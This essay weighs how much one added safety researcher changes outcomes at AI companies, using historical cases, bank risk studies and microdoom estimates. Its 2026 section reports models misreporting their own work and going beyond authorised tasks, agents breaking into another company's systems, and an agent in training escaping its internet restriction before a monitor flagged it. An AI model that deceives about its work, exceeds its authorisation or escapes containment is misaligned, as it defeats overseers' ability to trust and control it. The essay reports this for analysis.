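What the ten should work on depends on the competition. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, he thinks insiders at a careless one should focus on preventing it from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at other firms. If the careless company is ahead, he thinks its more responsible rivals should perhaps produce safety research that it can adopt. In both cases, he expects far more worried people outside the company than inside, and wants them to prepare methods that the ten can use.

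### What people at AI companies replied

Two of the sceptics who commented on *Ten people on the inside* work at AI companies, Shah at Google DeepMind and Zac Hatfield-Dodds at Anthropic. Hatfield-Dodds thought the essay far overestimated the influence and resources that safety staff would have at such a company.

Shah's biggest objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder, because production systems are complicated and even finding out how one works takes up other people's time. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers move on once something barely works, and then want a good reason before anyone risks breaking it. A defender of the essay answered that Google's systems are more complicated than most. Shah then allowed one exception, which was checking afterwards how the company's own staff had been using its AI. That would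 inconvenience only a few people, and the team could combine it with analysis the company wanted anyway.

He also doubted that the ten would be the right people. He wrote that a well-chosen group might achieve something, but ten AI safety researchers picked at random probably would not achieve much. A defender of the essay conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual in the field. If the engineer dislikes negotiating with other teams, she would probably achieve less in such a company than the essay suggests, however good her research is.

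If computing power were shared equally among a company's roughly 1,000 researchers, a team of ten would get 1 per cent. One commenter argued for 3 per cent because the company could justify many of the team's projects on other grounds. Shah expected perhaps 0.3 per cent, though about 1 per cent for a well-chosen team, because safety teams need less computing power than teams building more capable models and the company would get less from their work. Another commenter thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had once promised its team working on the alignment of very advanced AI.

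The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Shah did not base his argument on them, because he thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent. He and Shlegeris disagree more about how much trouble other employees will tolerate.

Other replies described ways the ten might never get started. The company could keep its teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misaligned AI cause problems and stop hiring them. It could also give its most advanced project to a small trusted group that excludes the ten. Shah said information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless someone works to prevent it, so the ten could be uninformed even if nobody meant to exclude them.

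These objections give more reason to doubt that ten people would help much than to doubt that ten are better than none. Even on Shah's account, a team could monitor how the company uses its own AI, and the team is worth having if nobody else would do that. Neither side has tested the scenario, and the answer probably varies between companies.

### The first safety hire and the hundredth

A reader asked whether the essay meant that fewer safety staff should resign from leading AI companies. Shlegeris replied that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He said his argument did not apply to Anthropic because many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add far less. He added that a job there might still make sense, especially for someone doing research that other companies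 could use.

To illustrate his reasoning, suppose each safety researcher at a company independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw in time. The first researcher raises the chance that somebody notices it from zero to 10 per cent. The eleventh matters only if the first ten all miss it, which happens about 35 per cent of the time, so she adds about 3.5 percentage points. The hundredth adds about 0.0003 of a point. This example exaggerates how quickly the benefit of adding researchers shrinks, because real teams divide up the work and a hundredth researcher would probably look where few others had.

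Crowding can also occur after the research is finished. If, as Shah says, a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, a small team may be enough to propose as many as it can make. More researchers would then give the company better proposals to choose from, but it would still adopt the same number. An extra engineer who makes changes easier to install could be worth more to that company than an extra researcher.

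The amount each new hire adds need not start falling with the second. One person cannot watch a monitoring system day and night, and has nobody to back her up in a meeting. The second and third hires may each add more than the first, because together they can do things that none of them could do alone. Comparing a team of ten with no team therefore does not show how much the first or the tenth person adds.

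As a company hires more safety researchers, the value of adding another falls faster for some routes than for others. Once somebody is doing each chore, a new hire has none left to take on, and another junior employee adds little to the number of potential whistleblowers. Research that other firms can adopt is useful beyond the company, so its value depends less on how many researchers the company already has. Efforts to change opinion inside a company may even become more effective as more people join them.

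A company's safety team may be small because the managers do not want one, so a small team is not enough reason to prefer that company. Each recruit would have more undone work to choose from but less chance of getting any of it adopted. The engineer in the example would have less undone work to choose from if her prospective employer already has around a hundred safety staff. She could ask the team what it left undone last year, and why. If it had good measures ready and other teams would not install them, another researcher will probably produce more measures that go unused. If nobody had time for a particular job that she could do, her effect may be closer to that of an early hire.

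## What the record shows about individuals and small safety teams

The engineer wants to know how often people in jobs like hers have changed what their employers did. AI companies are young and keep most of their decisions private, so it helps to start with older cases from medicine and spaceflight. For each case, she asks what would have happened without the person involved.

### A reviewer who could say no

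Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960, when it had only about a dozen medical officers to review applications for new drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). A month later she received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She later wrote that she was the newest person there and her supervisors had thought the application would be "a very easy one".

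According to the Science History Institute's *The Woman Who Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions*, the law at the time gave the agency 60 days to act on an application, and the company could go ahead if the agency did nothing. But a reviewer who thought the evidence inadequate could refuse the application without proving that the drug was dangerous. In UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey recalls that her first reaction to the file was that "this couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk". She refused the application, and kept refusing under what the FDA calls constant pressure from the company.

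She had no evidence at that point that thalidomide caused birth defects. The German physician Widukind Lenz first made that connection in November 1961, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, more than a year after Merrell applied. By then companies had sold the drug in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It had injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives a lower German figure of more than 2,500 and counts 17 American cases.

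If the 60 days had run out, it seems plausible that American sales would have injured anywhere from several hundred to several thousand children. Merrell could have started selling the drug by the end of 1960, and would probably have stopped about a year later, after Lenz's discovery. West Germany had roughly a million births a year, and four years of sales there injured about 5,000 children, or 1,250 a year. The United States had a little over four million births a year, so one year of sales at the same rate would have injured about 5,000 children. The number could have been much smaller, because the drug took time to become popular in Germany and Germans could buy it without a prescription.

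How much Kelsey herself changed depends on what another reviewer would have done with the same application. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* reports that her colleagues had already found discrepancies in the application's sections on chemistry and animal trials. WETA names two of them, Geismar and Oyama, who like Kelsey judged the application incomplete. Another medical officer could have relied on their objections and might well have refused the application at first.

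Continuing to refuse for more than a year would have been harder, and Kelsey was unusually well prepared to do it. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes how she had learned from research on malaria drugs that a mother and her unborn baby can react differently to the same drug. She had also reviewed papers for a medical journal and knew which doctors kept putting their names to weak ones. If another officer would have had an even chance of giving way before November 1961, then on the estimate of 5,000, Kelsey spared about 2,500 children on average. If the chance was one in ten, she spared about 500, which is still a large effect for someone in her first months at a job.

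### An engineer who could only object

Roger Boisjoly knew far more about the danger he warned of than Kelsey did about hers, but he had no power to stop a launch. He worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint held in the burning gas. On several flights, gas had got past the first O-ring. Six months before the Challenger disaster, Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the problem continued, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*.

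On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The lowest seal temperature on any previous flight had been 53°F (12°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from most of those involved in the discussions that evening. Boisjoly and his colleagues prepared a case for waiting, and Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, presented it to NASA managers by telephone. He recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so for a short time the engineers had stopped the launch.

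Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from the 53°F flight. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol told NASA to launch. Challenger broke apart just over a minute into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

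Boisjoly therefore had no effect on the launch, which went ahead as it would have without him. He may have helped win the first recommendation, but that took several people. Robert Ebeling had called the engineers together that afternoon, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA managers after his company had given in.

The engineers may have come closer to stopping the launch than that suggests. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument, because the NASA managers on the call treated it as settled. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that with this information he would not have launched below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it "highly unlikely" that decision-makers with all the facts would have gone ahead. But Thomas was speaking after seven people had died.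 Another NASA official, William Lucas, was certain that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Yet he admitted that on the morning of the launch he heard that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting for 53°F, and that he did not pass this on.

A delay would also have left the faulty joint in place. NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived six times in a row a restriction on launching with this problem. If Boisjoly had won that night, the shuttle would have flown on a warmer day, and somebody would have had to win the same argument the next winter.

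His testimony suggests why he lost. When NASA managers asked him to quantify his concern, he had no data to do it with. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to contradict him. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove the rockets would fail, which they couldn't do. In Kelsey's case, Merrell had to satisfy her that thalidomide was safe, so she never had to prove it was harmful.

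NASA also had a written list of conditions that would stop a launch, and the temperature of the joints was not on it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to add a new rule on the eve of a launch. Thomas said he would have expected such a limit to be on the list, and that he would have obeyed it. Boisjoly might have achieved more by getting 53°F onto that list in the summer of 1985 than by winning any argument the following January. Shah's advice to agree in advance on the results that would stop a release applies the same idea to AI.

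### Why famous cases mislead

If NASA had waited for a warm day, Challenger would probably have returned safely. Boisjoly would then have been an engineer who delayed a launch over a fault that earlier crews had survived. When someone prevents a disaster, usually nobody finds out that it would have happened. Kelsey is an exception only because other countries sold thalidomide, so everyone could see the harm it caused there. An AI company that holds back a dangerous model will seldom have such a comparison, unless a rival releases a very similar one.

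We also hear little about people who were wrong, such as an engineer who objected to a flight that then went perfectly. A reviewer who delays a harmless medicine does not become a national hero, and patients may suffer while they wait for it.

This selection can have a large effect. In an illustrative case, 200 engineers each object to a different launch. Managers overrule 150 of them and listen to the other 50. In both groups, one launch in 50 would end in disaster if it went ahead. Three of the overruled engineers become famous for having been right. One of the 50 prevents a disaster, but nobody ever knows. The other 196 engineers objected to launches that would have been fine. Someone who read only about the famous three would conclude that such warnings are always right and always ignored, when 2 per cent were right and managers heeded a quarter.

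For about a minute, Boisjoly seemed to be one of the 196. He had expected that if the seals failed, they would fail on the launch pad, and in an interview quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio he described his colleagues' relief when the shuttle rose safely. He was right about the danger but wrong about the timing. An AI researcher could make the same kind of mistake, and if the first release she warned about went well, her colleagues might stop listening to her before the second.

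Most retellings of these stories also credit one person, though about ten engineers joined the private discussion at Thiokol and three reviewers worked on the thalidomide file. A reader choosing a career is more likely to be the second or third person to notice a problem than the Kelsey or Boisjoly she naturally imagines herself to be. In that case, her effect depends on whether the others would have managed without her.

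Kelsey's post gave her the right to refuse, so she could block a drug even when the company disliked her and her superiors doubted her. Boisjoly had no such right and needed somebody else to agree with him. Most safety researchers at AI companies, including Shah's team at Google DeepMind, are in Boisjoly's position.

### Do stronger risk departments prevent losses?

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by studying many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong. Banks are useful for this because they employ risk managers to restrain colleagues who profit from taking risks, their losses are public, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at about the same time.

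Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study that the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, examined 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts about the bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
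- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They then measured each bank's "tail risk", its average loss in share value on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank over the whole period, this was 4.7 per cent a day.

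Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on risk management, a fairly ordinary gap between two banks, had about 10.6 per cent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same gap was associated with 5.4 to 13.2 per cent less tail risk, depending on the method. The larger figure came from comparing each bank with itself in other years. For the average bank, those reductions would lower the loss on a bad day from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent.

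However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk managers, in which case the risk managers would be a sign of caution and might contribute little to it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. The banks with the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did. A newly hired risk manager may also fail to change a bank's habits if bad experiences don't change them.

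To separate the two explanations, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, which the bank's own culture should have little influence on. Higher predicted scores were still linked with lower risk. This suggests that risk management itself accounts for part of the lower risk, though banks of similar size also face similar markets and regulators. The researchers think both explanations are partly true and very hard to tell apart. In an early result, banks with strong risk management also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted more fully for bank size.

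Four of the six facts in the score concern the existence, rank and pay of one senior officer, and the other two concern the board. None measures how many people work on risk. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so having one could no longer distinguish the banks that did well from those that did badly. The study therefore supports giving the people who restrain risk more standing in the company. It can't show what a bank gained from its fiftieth risk analyst, whose role is much closer to the job the engineer has been offered.

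### OpenAI's long-term safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Few safety teams had ever had such an offer. But because the promise didn't cover computing power secured later, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more. If the total had quadrupled, the share would have fallen to 5 per cent.

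The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They had seniority and a public promise, but they relied on the company's leadership to keep that promise. That November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and three directors who had focused on long-term safety lost their seats. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, with Leike saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four years.

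By August, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there. He told Goldman that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was counting from outside, and OpenAI did not publish its own figure. He said the departures were uncoordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up". A company spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

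As far as outsiders can tell, the team had considerable influence on OpenAI's products but very little on its priorities. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers whose main concern was far more advanced systems. Those methods stop models from using racist language or helping to write malware, which makes the models easier to sell. Nobody can say what the company would have done without the team.

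The remaining staff also kept some influence. Some moved to other teams, where they continued similar work. Sixteen people is more than the ten in Shlegeris's scenario, but he assumed the company would leave the ten alone. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on risks, and said that those who thought mainly about long-term safety were increasingly marginalized.

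Kokotajlo's attempt to influence events from outside had mixed results. He and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to a California state senator in support of SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Kokotajlo's public criticism did give outsiders a rare view of the company, and he could speak with authority because he had worked there. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, and that he regretted not leaving sooner. People are poor judges of their own impact, but both his assessment and his regret are useful to someone considering a similar job.

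The story became public because people resigned. Reporters would have had much less to write about if a researcher had stayed and quietly persuaded another team to install a safeguard. Cases from AI companies therefore have their own selection bias, which probably makes safety staff look less effective than they are.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI made a decision that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In September 2026, after internal tests, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

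The model was better than its predecessor in other ways. It was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The safety staff therefore had to weigh an improvement against a fault, and the fault led the company to give up a planned launch. The engineer hopes her test for hidden abilities will have this kind of effect.

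OpenAI had planned an October launch and would probably have gone ahead if the tests had not been run. But it had other reasons to stop. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product, and customers would have found out. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another failure would have done it more harm. An equally thorough test that revealed a danger customers would never notice might not have stopped the launch.

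Any one tester's contribution is even harder to determine. Jain described a standard the company applied to the model, and an established testing team would probably have caught faults this noticeable with one fewer member. The people who persuaded OpenAI to adopt the standard, some of whom may have left by then, may have had more influence than the testers.

OpenAI also planned to find out what had gone wrong with the model and keep refining it, according to Digital Trends. Jain told reporters that the bar is particularly high for models the company releases to users, which leaves open how it treats models only its staff use. Some of the dangers that worry safety researchers would arise inside the company first.

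A worrying test result does not always stop a release either. Earlier that month, OpenAI had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating it "critical" for cybersecurity. This rating meant that, with the right tools, the model could find new weaknesses in well-protected systems and devise attacks on them without human help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

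An incident the same month shows more clearly what routine safety work can achieve. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training and some other uses of its most capable models while it added precautions. If nobody had built that monitor, the agent might have gone on for much longer. The delay after the alert also suggests work for another employee, since shortening it would need no new scientific discovery.

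Employees have also acted together, as when more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Signing required no authority, and one more signature would hardly have mattered. A new recruit could have had a larger effect by persuading hesitant colleagues to sign, particularly early on, when the list of names was short and joining it would have looked risky. The letter's effect is hard to judge because the heads of the companies were making similar appeals. Rai reports that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for slower development that September. Employees may have pushed their leaders towards that position, or felt safe signing because their leaders already held it.

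Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is more people than Glass.ai had found working full time on safety there, although the two kinds of work only partly overlap. A manager who brought such a move forward by a month would have added more than twelve years of work, far more than one recruit could do in a typical stay at the company. If the engineer's prospective employer can reassign people on this scale, she should ask whether the job requires skills that the company's product engineers lack.

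## From one more researcher to a change in probability

The cases from medicine, spaceflight and AI companies show that safety staff sometimes change what an organisation does, but the engineer can't work out from them how much she would change the chance of success. People usually estimate this by guessing how much risk the whole field removes, then working out how much of that reduction depends on one more person. Two people who make the same guess about the field can do the second step differently, and one's answer can be several times the other's.

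The estimates are so small that some people express them in microdooms instead of percentage points. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. The friend's 0.01 of a percentage point is 100 microdooms. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, preventing one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average.

People can compare work in microdooms without agreeing on how many people the future might hold, but they do need to agree on how long the danger will last, because the unit measures total risk. A safeguard that protects humanity for ten years removes a much larger share of the total risk if the danger lasts ten years than if it lasts a thousand.

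### Dividing the total by the headcount

The simplest method gives everyone in the field an equal share:

average effect = total reduction in risk ÷ number of people

A table of estimates from 2022 uses this method. Its author gave the research community a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would cause one by default and safety work could plausibly matter. With 1,000 people in the field, each person's share is 100 microdooms, or 10 if such scenarios have only a 10 per cent chance of arising. The author concluded that a safety career looks unimportant only to someone who is very confident of several sceptical beliefs, such as that the field will have plenty of staff and still be very unlikely to help.

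The estimate should count everyone who will have worked on the problem by the time it matters, but nobody knows that number. Too low a count overstates how much each person matters. The 2022 table's lowest figure was 100 people over the next 20 years, and a reader objected that more than 100 were already working on the problem.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much the estimate depends on its inputs. In its pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers have a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point, so the average share per researcher is 0.01 microdooms. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50 per cent chance of lowering it by 5 percentage points, so the average share is 10 microdooms, a thousand times as much. With further assumptions about population and lifespans, the author values the work at between one life saved per year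 and one every five minutes.

A reader of those estimates asked whether most safety researchers work on product safety, which may have little to do with extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers do anything worthwhile should adjust the figures. The average share of those 200 would then be ten times as large, and everyone else's would be zero. The engineer would need to know which group her job falls into.

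Even if the average is correct, she would probably add less than that by joining. As a commenter on the 2022 table pointed out, a community of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

The table's author accepted the point and added a correction that makes each new researcher contribute slightly less than the one before. Users of the table set the rate of decline by estimating how much the community would achieve at half its size. If half the people would achieve two-thirds as much, the next recruit adds about 46 per cent of the average researcher's contribution. If half would achieve three-quarters as much, the next recruit adds only about 27 per cent.

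Another reader thought nobody could determine the shape of this curve. A brilliant researcher might be a hundred times better than anyone else and still be unable to solve the problem alone, while an organisation of such people could. In that case, the value of each recruit would rise before it fell. This is a fair objection to any smooth formula, but it doesn't justify using the equal share, which is also a guess about the shape of the curve.

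### Adding people to a growing field

A different estimate, made when the field had about 350 people, builds diminishing returns in from the start. The formula that matches its published result is:

effect of one more person = R × ln((N + 1) ÷ N) ÷ ln(M)

N is the current number of people, M is the size of an ideal workforce, and R is how much risk would fall if the field grew from almost nothing to M. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time its input doubles, so growing from 100 people to 200 reduces risk as much as growing from 10,000 to 20,000.

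The estimate sets M at 100,000 people and R at 20 percentage points. With 350 people already at work, the calculation is:

0.2 × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.0000496

That is just under 50 microdooms, and the published figure is 49. For the 1,100 people in the running example, the same formula gives about 16. If the field has already grown to 3,000, it gives about 6.

The friend may have quoted the average researcher's effect instead of the effect of adding one more. With these inputs, the formula implies that the first 1,100 people have already lowered the risk by about 12 percentage points, an average of 0.011 of a point each, which is close to the friend's 0.01. The next person would lower it by only about one-seventh of that average.

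This curve is unreliable for very small fields. It gives the first researcher no effect and the second an effect of 1.2 percentage points, more than 700 times the engineer's. Changing the curve's shape or the size of the ideal workforce alters the engineer's effect less than one might expect. A gentler curve, with the same 20-point total but only mildly diminishing returns for the first hundred or so people, would give her about 24 microdooms. The original curve would give her about 11 if the ideal workforce were 10 million people instead of 100,000.

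The 20 points matter much more, because the answer is proportional to them. If even an ideal workforce could lower the risk by only 0.2 of a point, the engineer would add 0.16 microdooms. The estimate also includes a straight-line version, in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points and each career adds 10 microdooms. Its author observed that all his versions gave at least one microdoom. They agree largely because each assumes that safety work can remove 10 or 20 points of risk, which a sceptic doubts.

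### When a few people do most of the good

So far every researcher has been equally productive. The same set of estimates includes one in which impact follows a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed pattern. Here the top 10 per cent of people do 90 per cent of the good. The 350 people in the field have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, with these results:

| Position in the field | Microdooms |
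|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 31 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile, so at least nine people in ten achieve less than the average. These figures are shares of what the current field has done, so they don't measure what a new person would add.

Someone who has no idea how she ranks in the field should still use the mean to estimate her expected impact. She could be anyone in the field, and nine-tenths of her expected impact comes from the one-in-ten chance that she is in the top group. The 2022 table's author gave this advice and added that people should reconsider their careers if they later learn they are unlikely to be among the best.

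The engineer probably knows something about her rank already. Someone who commented on the table thought that a person with published research who could get into a leading doctoral programme should expect much more impact than someone without those advantages. Her job offer is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly everyone she would compare herself with has also had one.

If newcomers add 16 microdooms on average, and their productivity varies as much as that of the people in the table, the median newcomer adds only about 1.7 and one at the 90th percentile adds about 15. The running example's figure is therefore too high for most people who might take the job and far too low for a few.

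Measured research output is less unequal than this. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which about 20 per cent of tenured staff produced half the output. But output is not the same as impact, and a few papers can matter more than all the rest. Woods and Ace suggest that a new researcher might be a year away from the crucial insight. One of their readers doubted that progress in a field is related to the number of people in it at all. If progress depends on rare insights, adding a person is like buying one more lottery ticket. Nearly every ticket loses, but the mean is still the right average to use.

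### A fixed cut in risk for each doubling of effort

The commenter who objected to equal shares proposed another method. Each time the field doubles the total work it has ever done, adjusted for quality, the remaining risk falls by the same fraction. If E is the total effort, e the effort one person adds, p the present risk and r the fraction removed by each doubling, then for a small e:

effect of one person ≈ p × r × e ÷ (E × ln 2)

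This formula removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, so its answer depends directly on the starting chance of success. The logarithmic formula instead subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from the risk for each doubling.

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, used this method in April 2026 to build a calculator that compares a safety career with donating to charity. The result is the size of the donation that would do as much good if given to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Hazem's example is a student who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Hazem assumes that safety research no longer matters after that. Because new graduates produce less than experienced researchers, the 3.6 years count as 1.7 years of average work. This adjustment is rough because it assumes beginners produce as much as the less productive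 half of Kyvik's researchers, many of whom were tenured.

The calculation runs as follows, with the inputs that Hazem states:

1. The field's total effort is about 15,000 researcher-years. An extra 1.7 years is about 0.00016 of a doubling.
2. At 5 per cent per doubling, this lowers the risk by about 8 parts in a million of its present level.
3. The present risk of catastrophe is 0.75 per cent, so the reduction is about 0.063 microdooms.
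4. Someone else would have done most of the work anyway. A replacement factor of 30 per cent leaves about 0.019 microdooms.
5. About 90 billion present and future people are at stake, after allowing for other causes of extinction and a chance that humanity recovers. The expected gain is about 1,700 lives.
6. At $4,000 for each life GiveWell's charities save, the career is worth about $6.8 million.

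The published answer is $13.6 million, twice as much. Hazem argues elsewhere in the article that AGI's arrival would make some donations redundant, which raises the effective cost of saving a life to about $5,400. Using that figure brings the total to about $9.2 million, which is still too low, and it is probably the wrong figure to use here. Hazem says a donor would have to give $18.4 million in mid-career to match the $13.6 million, and the difference between those sums is the same adjustment for AGI. The $13.6 million therefore seems to use the cost before that adjustment, $4,000 per life.

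A return of 10 per cent per doubling instead of 5 would roughly close the gap. But Hazem also reports that lowering the return to 3 per cent cuts the value of the career from $5.1 million a year to $1 million. Lowering it from 5 per cent should leave about $3 million, and lowering it from 10 per cent should leave about $1.5 million. In a comment, Hazem gives the return as 7 per cent, which fits neither result. The published answer does not follow from the published inputs, and the cause is unclear.

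Hazem has acknowledged a different and much larger error. The article attributed the 0.75 per cent risk of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent, about 33 times as high, and that 0.75 per cent was lower than every individual member's forecast. Hazem could not say where the number had come from, and thought it had probably gone unchecked while Claude, an AI model, was helping to find sources.

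With everything else unchanged, a 25 per cent risk raises the reworked result from 0.019 microdooms ($6.8 million) to 0.63 microdooms (about $226 million). The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable and that the correction strengthened the case for safety work. But Hazem warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the article only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

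In a forecasting tournament whose results appeared in 2023, superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and experts put it at 3 per cent. A sceptic could therefore defend using 0.75 per cent, even though that was not Samotsvety's estimate. But six weeks passed before anyone publicly noticed an error of this size, partly because nobody has an independent measurement to check the result against.

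One very low input is enough to justify rejecting safety work, because all the inputs multiply together. Hazem argues that a person would have to hold many sceptical beliefs at once, but if each doubling of effort removes 0.005 per cent of the risk instead of 5 per cent, the $6.8 million becomes about $6,800 with every other input unchanged.

### Estimating how much time a researcher saves

A researcher can also matter by helping the field finish its work sooner. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* converts how much someone speeds up progress on alignment into a probability. Its author calls the assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and doesn't know whether better ones would raise or lower the results. One assumption is that people know exactly how much they would speed up progress. The author thinks this does little harm when the effect is small but could make the estimate completely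 wrong in extreme cases, which would include a researcher who has a rare but decisive insight.

A much simpler example shows how such a calculation works. Suppose 1,100 researchers need ten more years to make advanced AI safe, and there is a 2 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives during the last of those years. If one more researcher speeds up the work in proportion, the field finishes a little over three days earlier. Without her, dangerous AI that arrived in those three days would come before the safety work was finished. The chance of that is about 180 microdooms.

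That is more than ten times the logarithmic estimate. The gap shrinks if large teams work less efficiently. If doubling the number of researchers makes the work only 25 per cent faster, the engineer adds about 59 microdooms. Even that figure assumes that safety research can be finished, and that companies will use the results as soon as it is. The history of OpenAI's long-term safety team gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

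### The number nobody has measured

All these methods require an estimate of how much safety work reduces risk, and nobody has measured that. Hazem's 5 per cent comes from the comment on the 2022 table, where 5 to 10 per cent per doubling was a supposition made without evidence. Hazem found no better source and wrote "I'll have to make it up". The 20 points in the logarithmic estimate have no firmer basis.

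The table below shows the running example with only this input changed. The field has 1,100 people, and the first column gives the number of percentage points that doubling the field would add to the chance of success.

| Points added by doubling the field | Microdooms from one more researcher | After the 30 per cent replacement factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 4.7 |
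| 4 | 52 | 16 |
| 8 | 105 | 31 |

The third row is the logarithmic estimate. The last two rows apply the commenter's range of 5 to 10 per cent to the 80 per cent chance of failure in the example, although he meant that range for doublings of all past work, which happen more slowly than doublings of the headcount. The answers in the table differ by a factor of about 800, and reasonable people could defend any row. Someone who thinks today's research will be useless against future systems would estimate zero.

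Better data is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The logarithmic estimate implies that the field's growth between 2022 and 2025 raised the chance of success by about 1.8 percentage points. That change is too small to detect when leaders in the field disagree so widely about the risk. No one could infer it from the outcome either, because the world will develop advanced AI only once.

### The figure for the engineer

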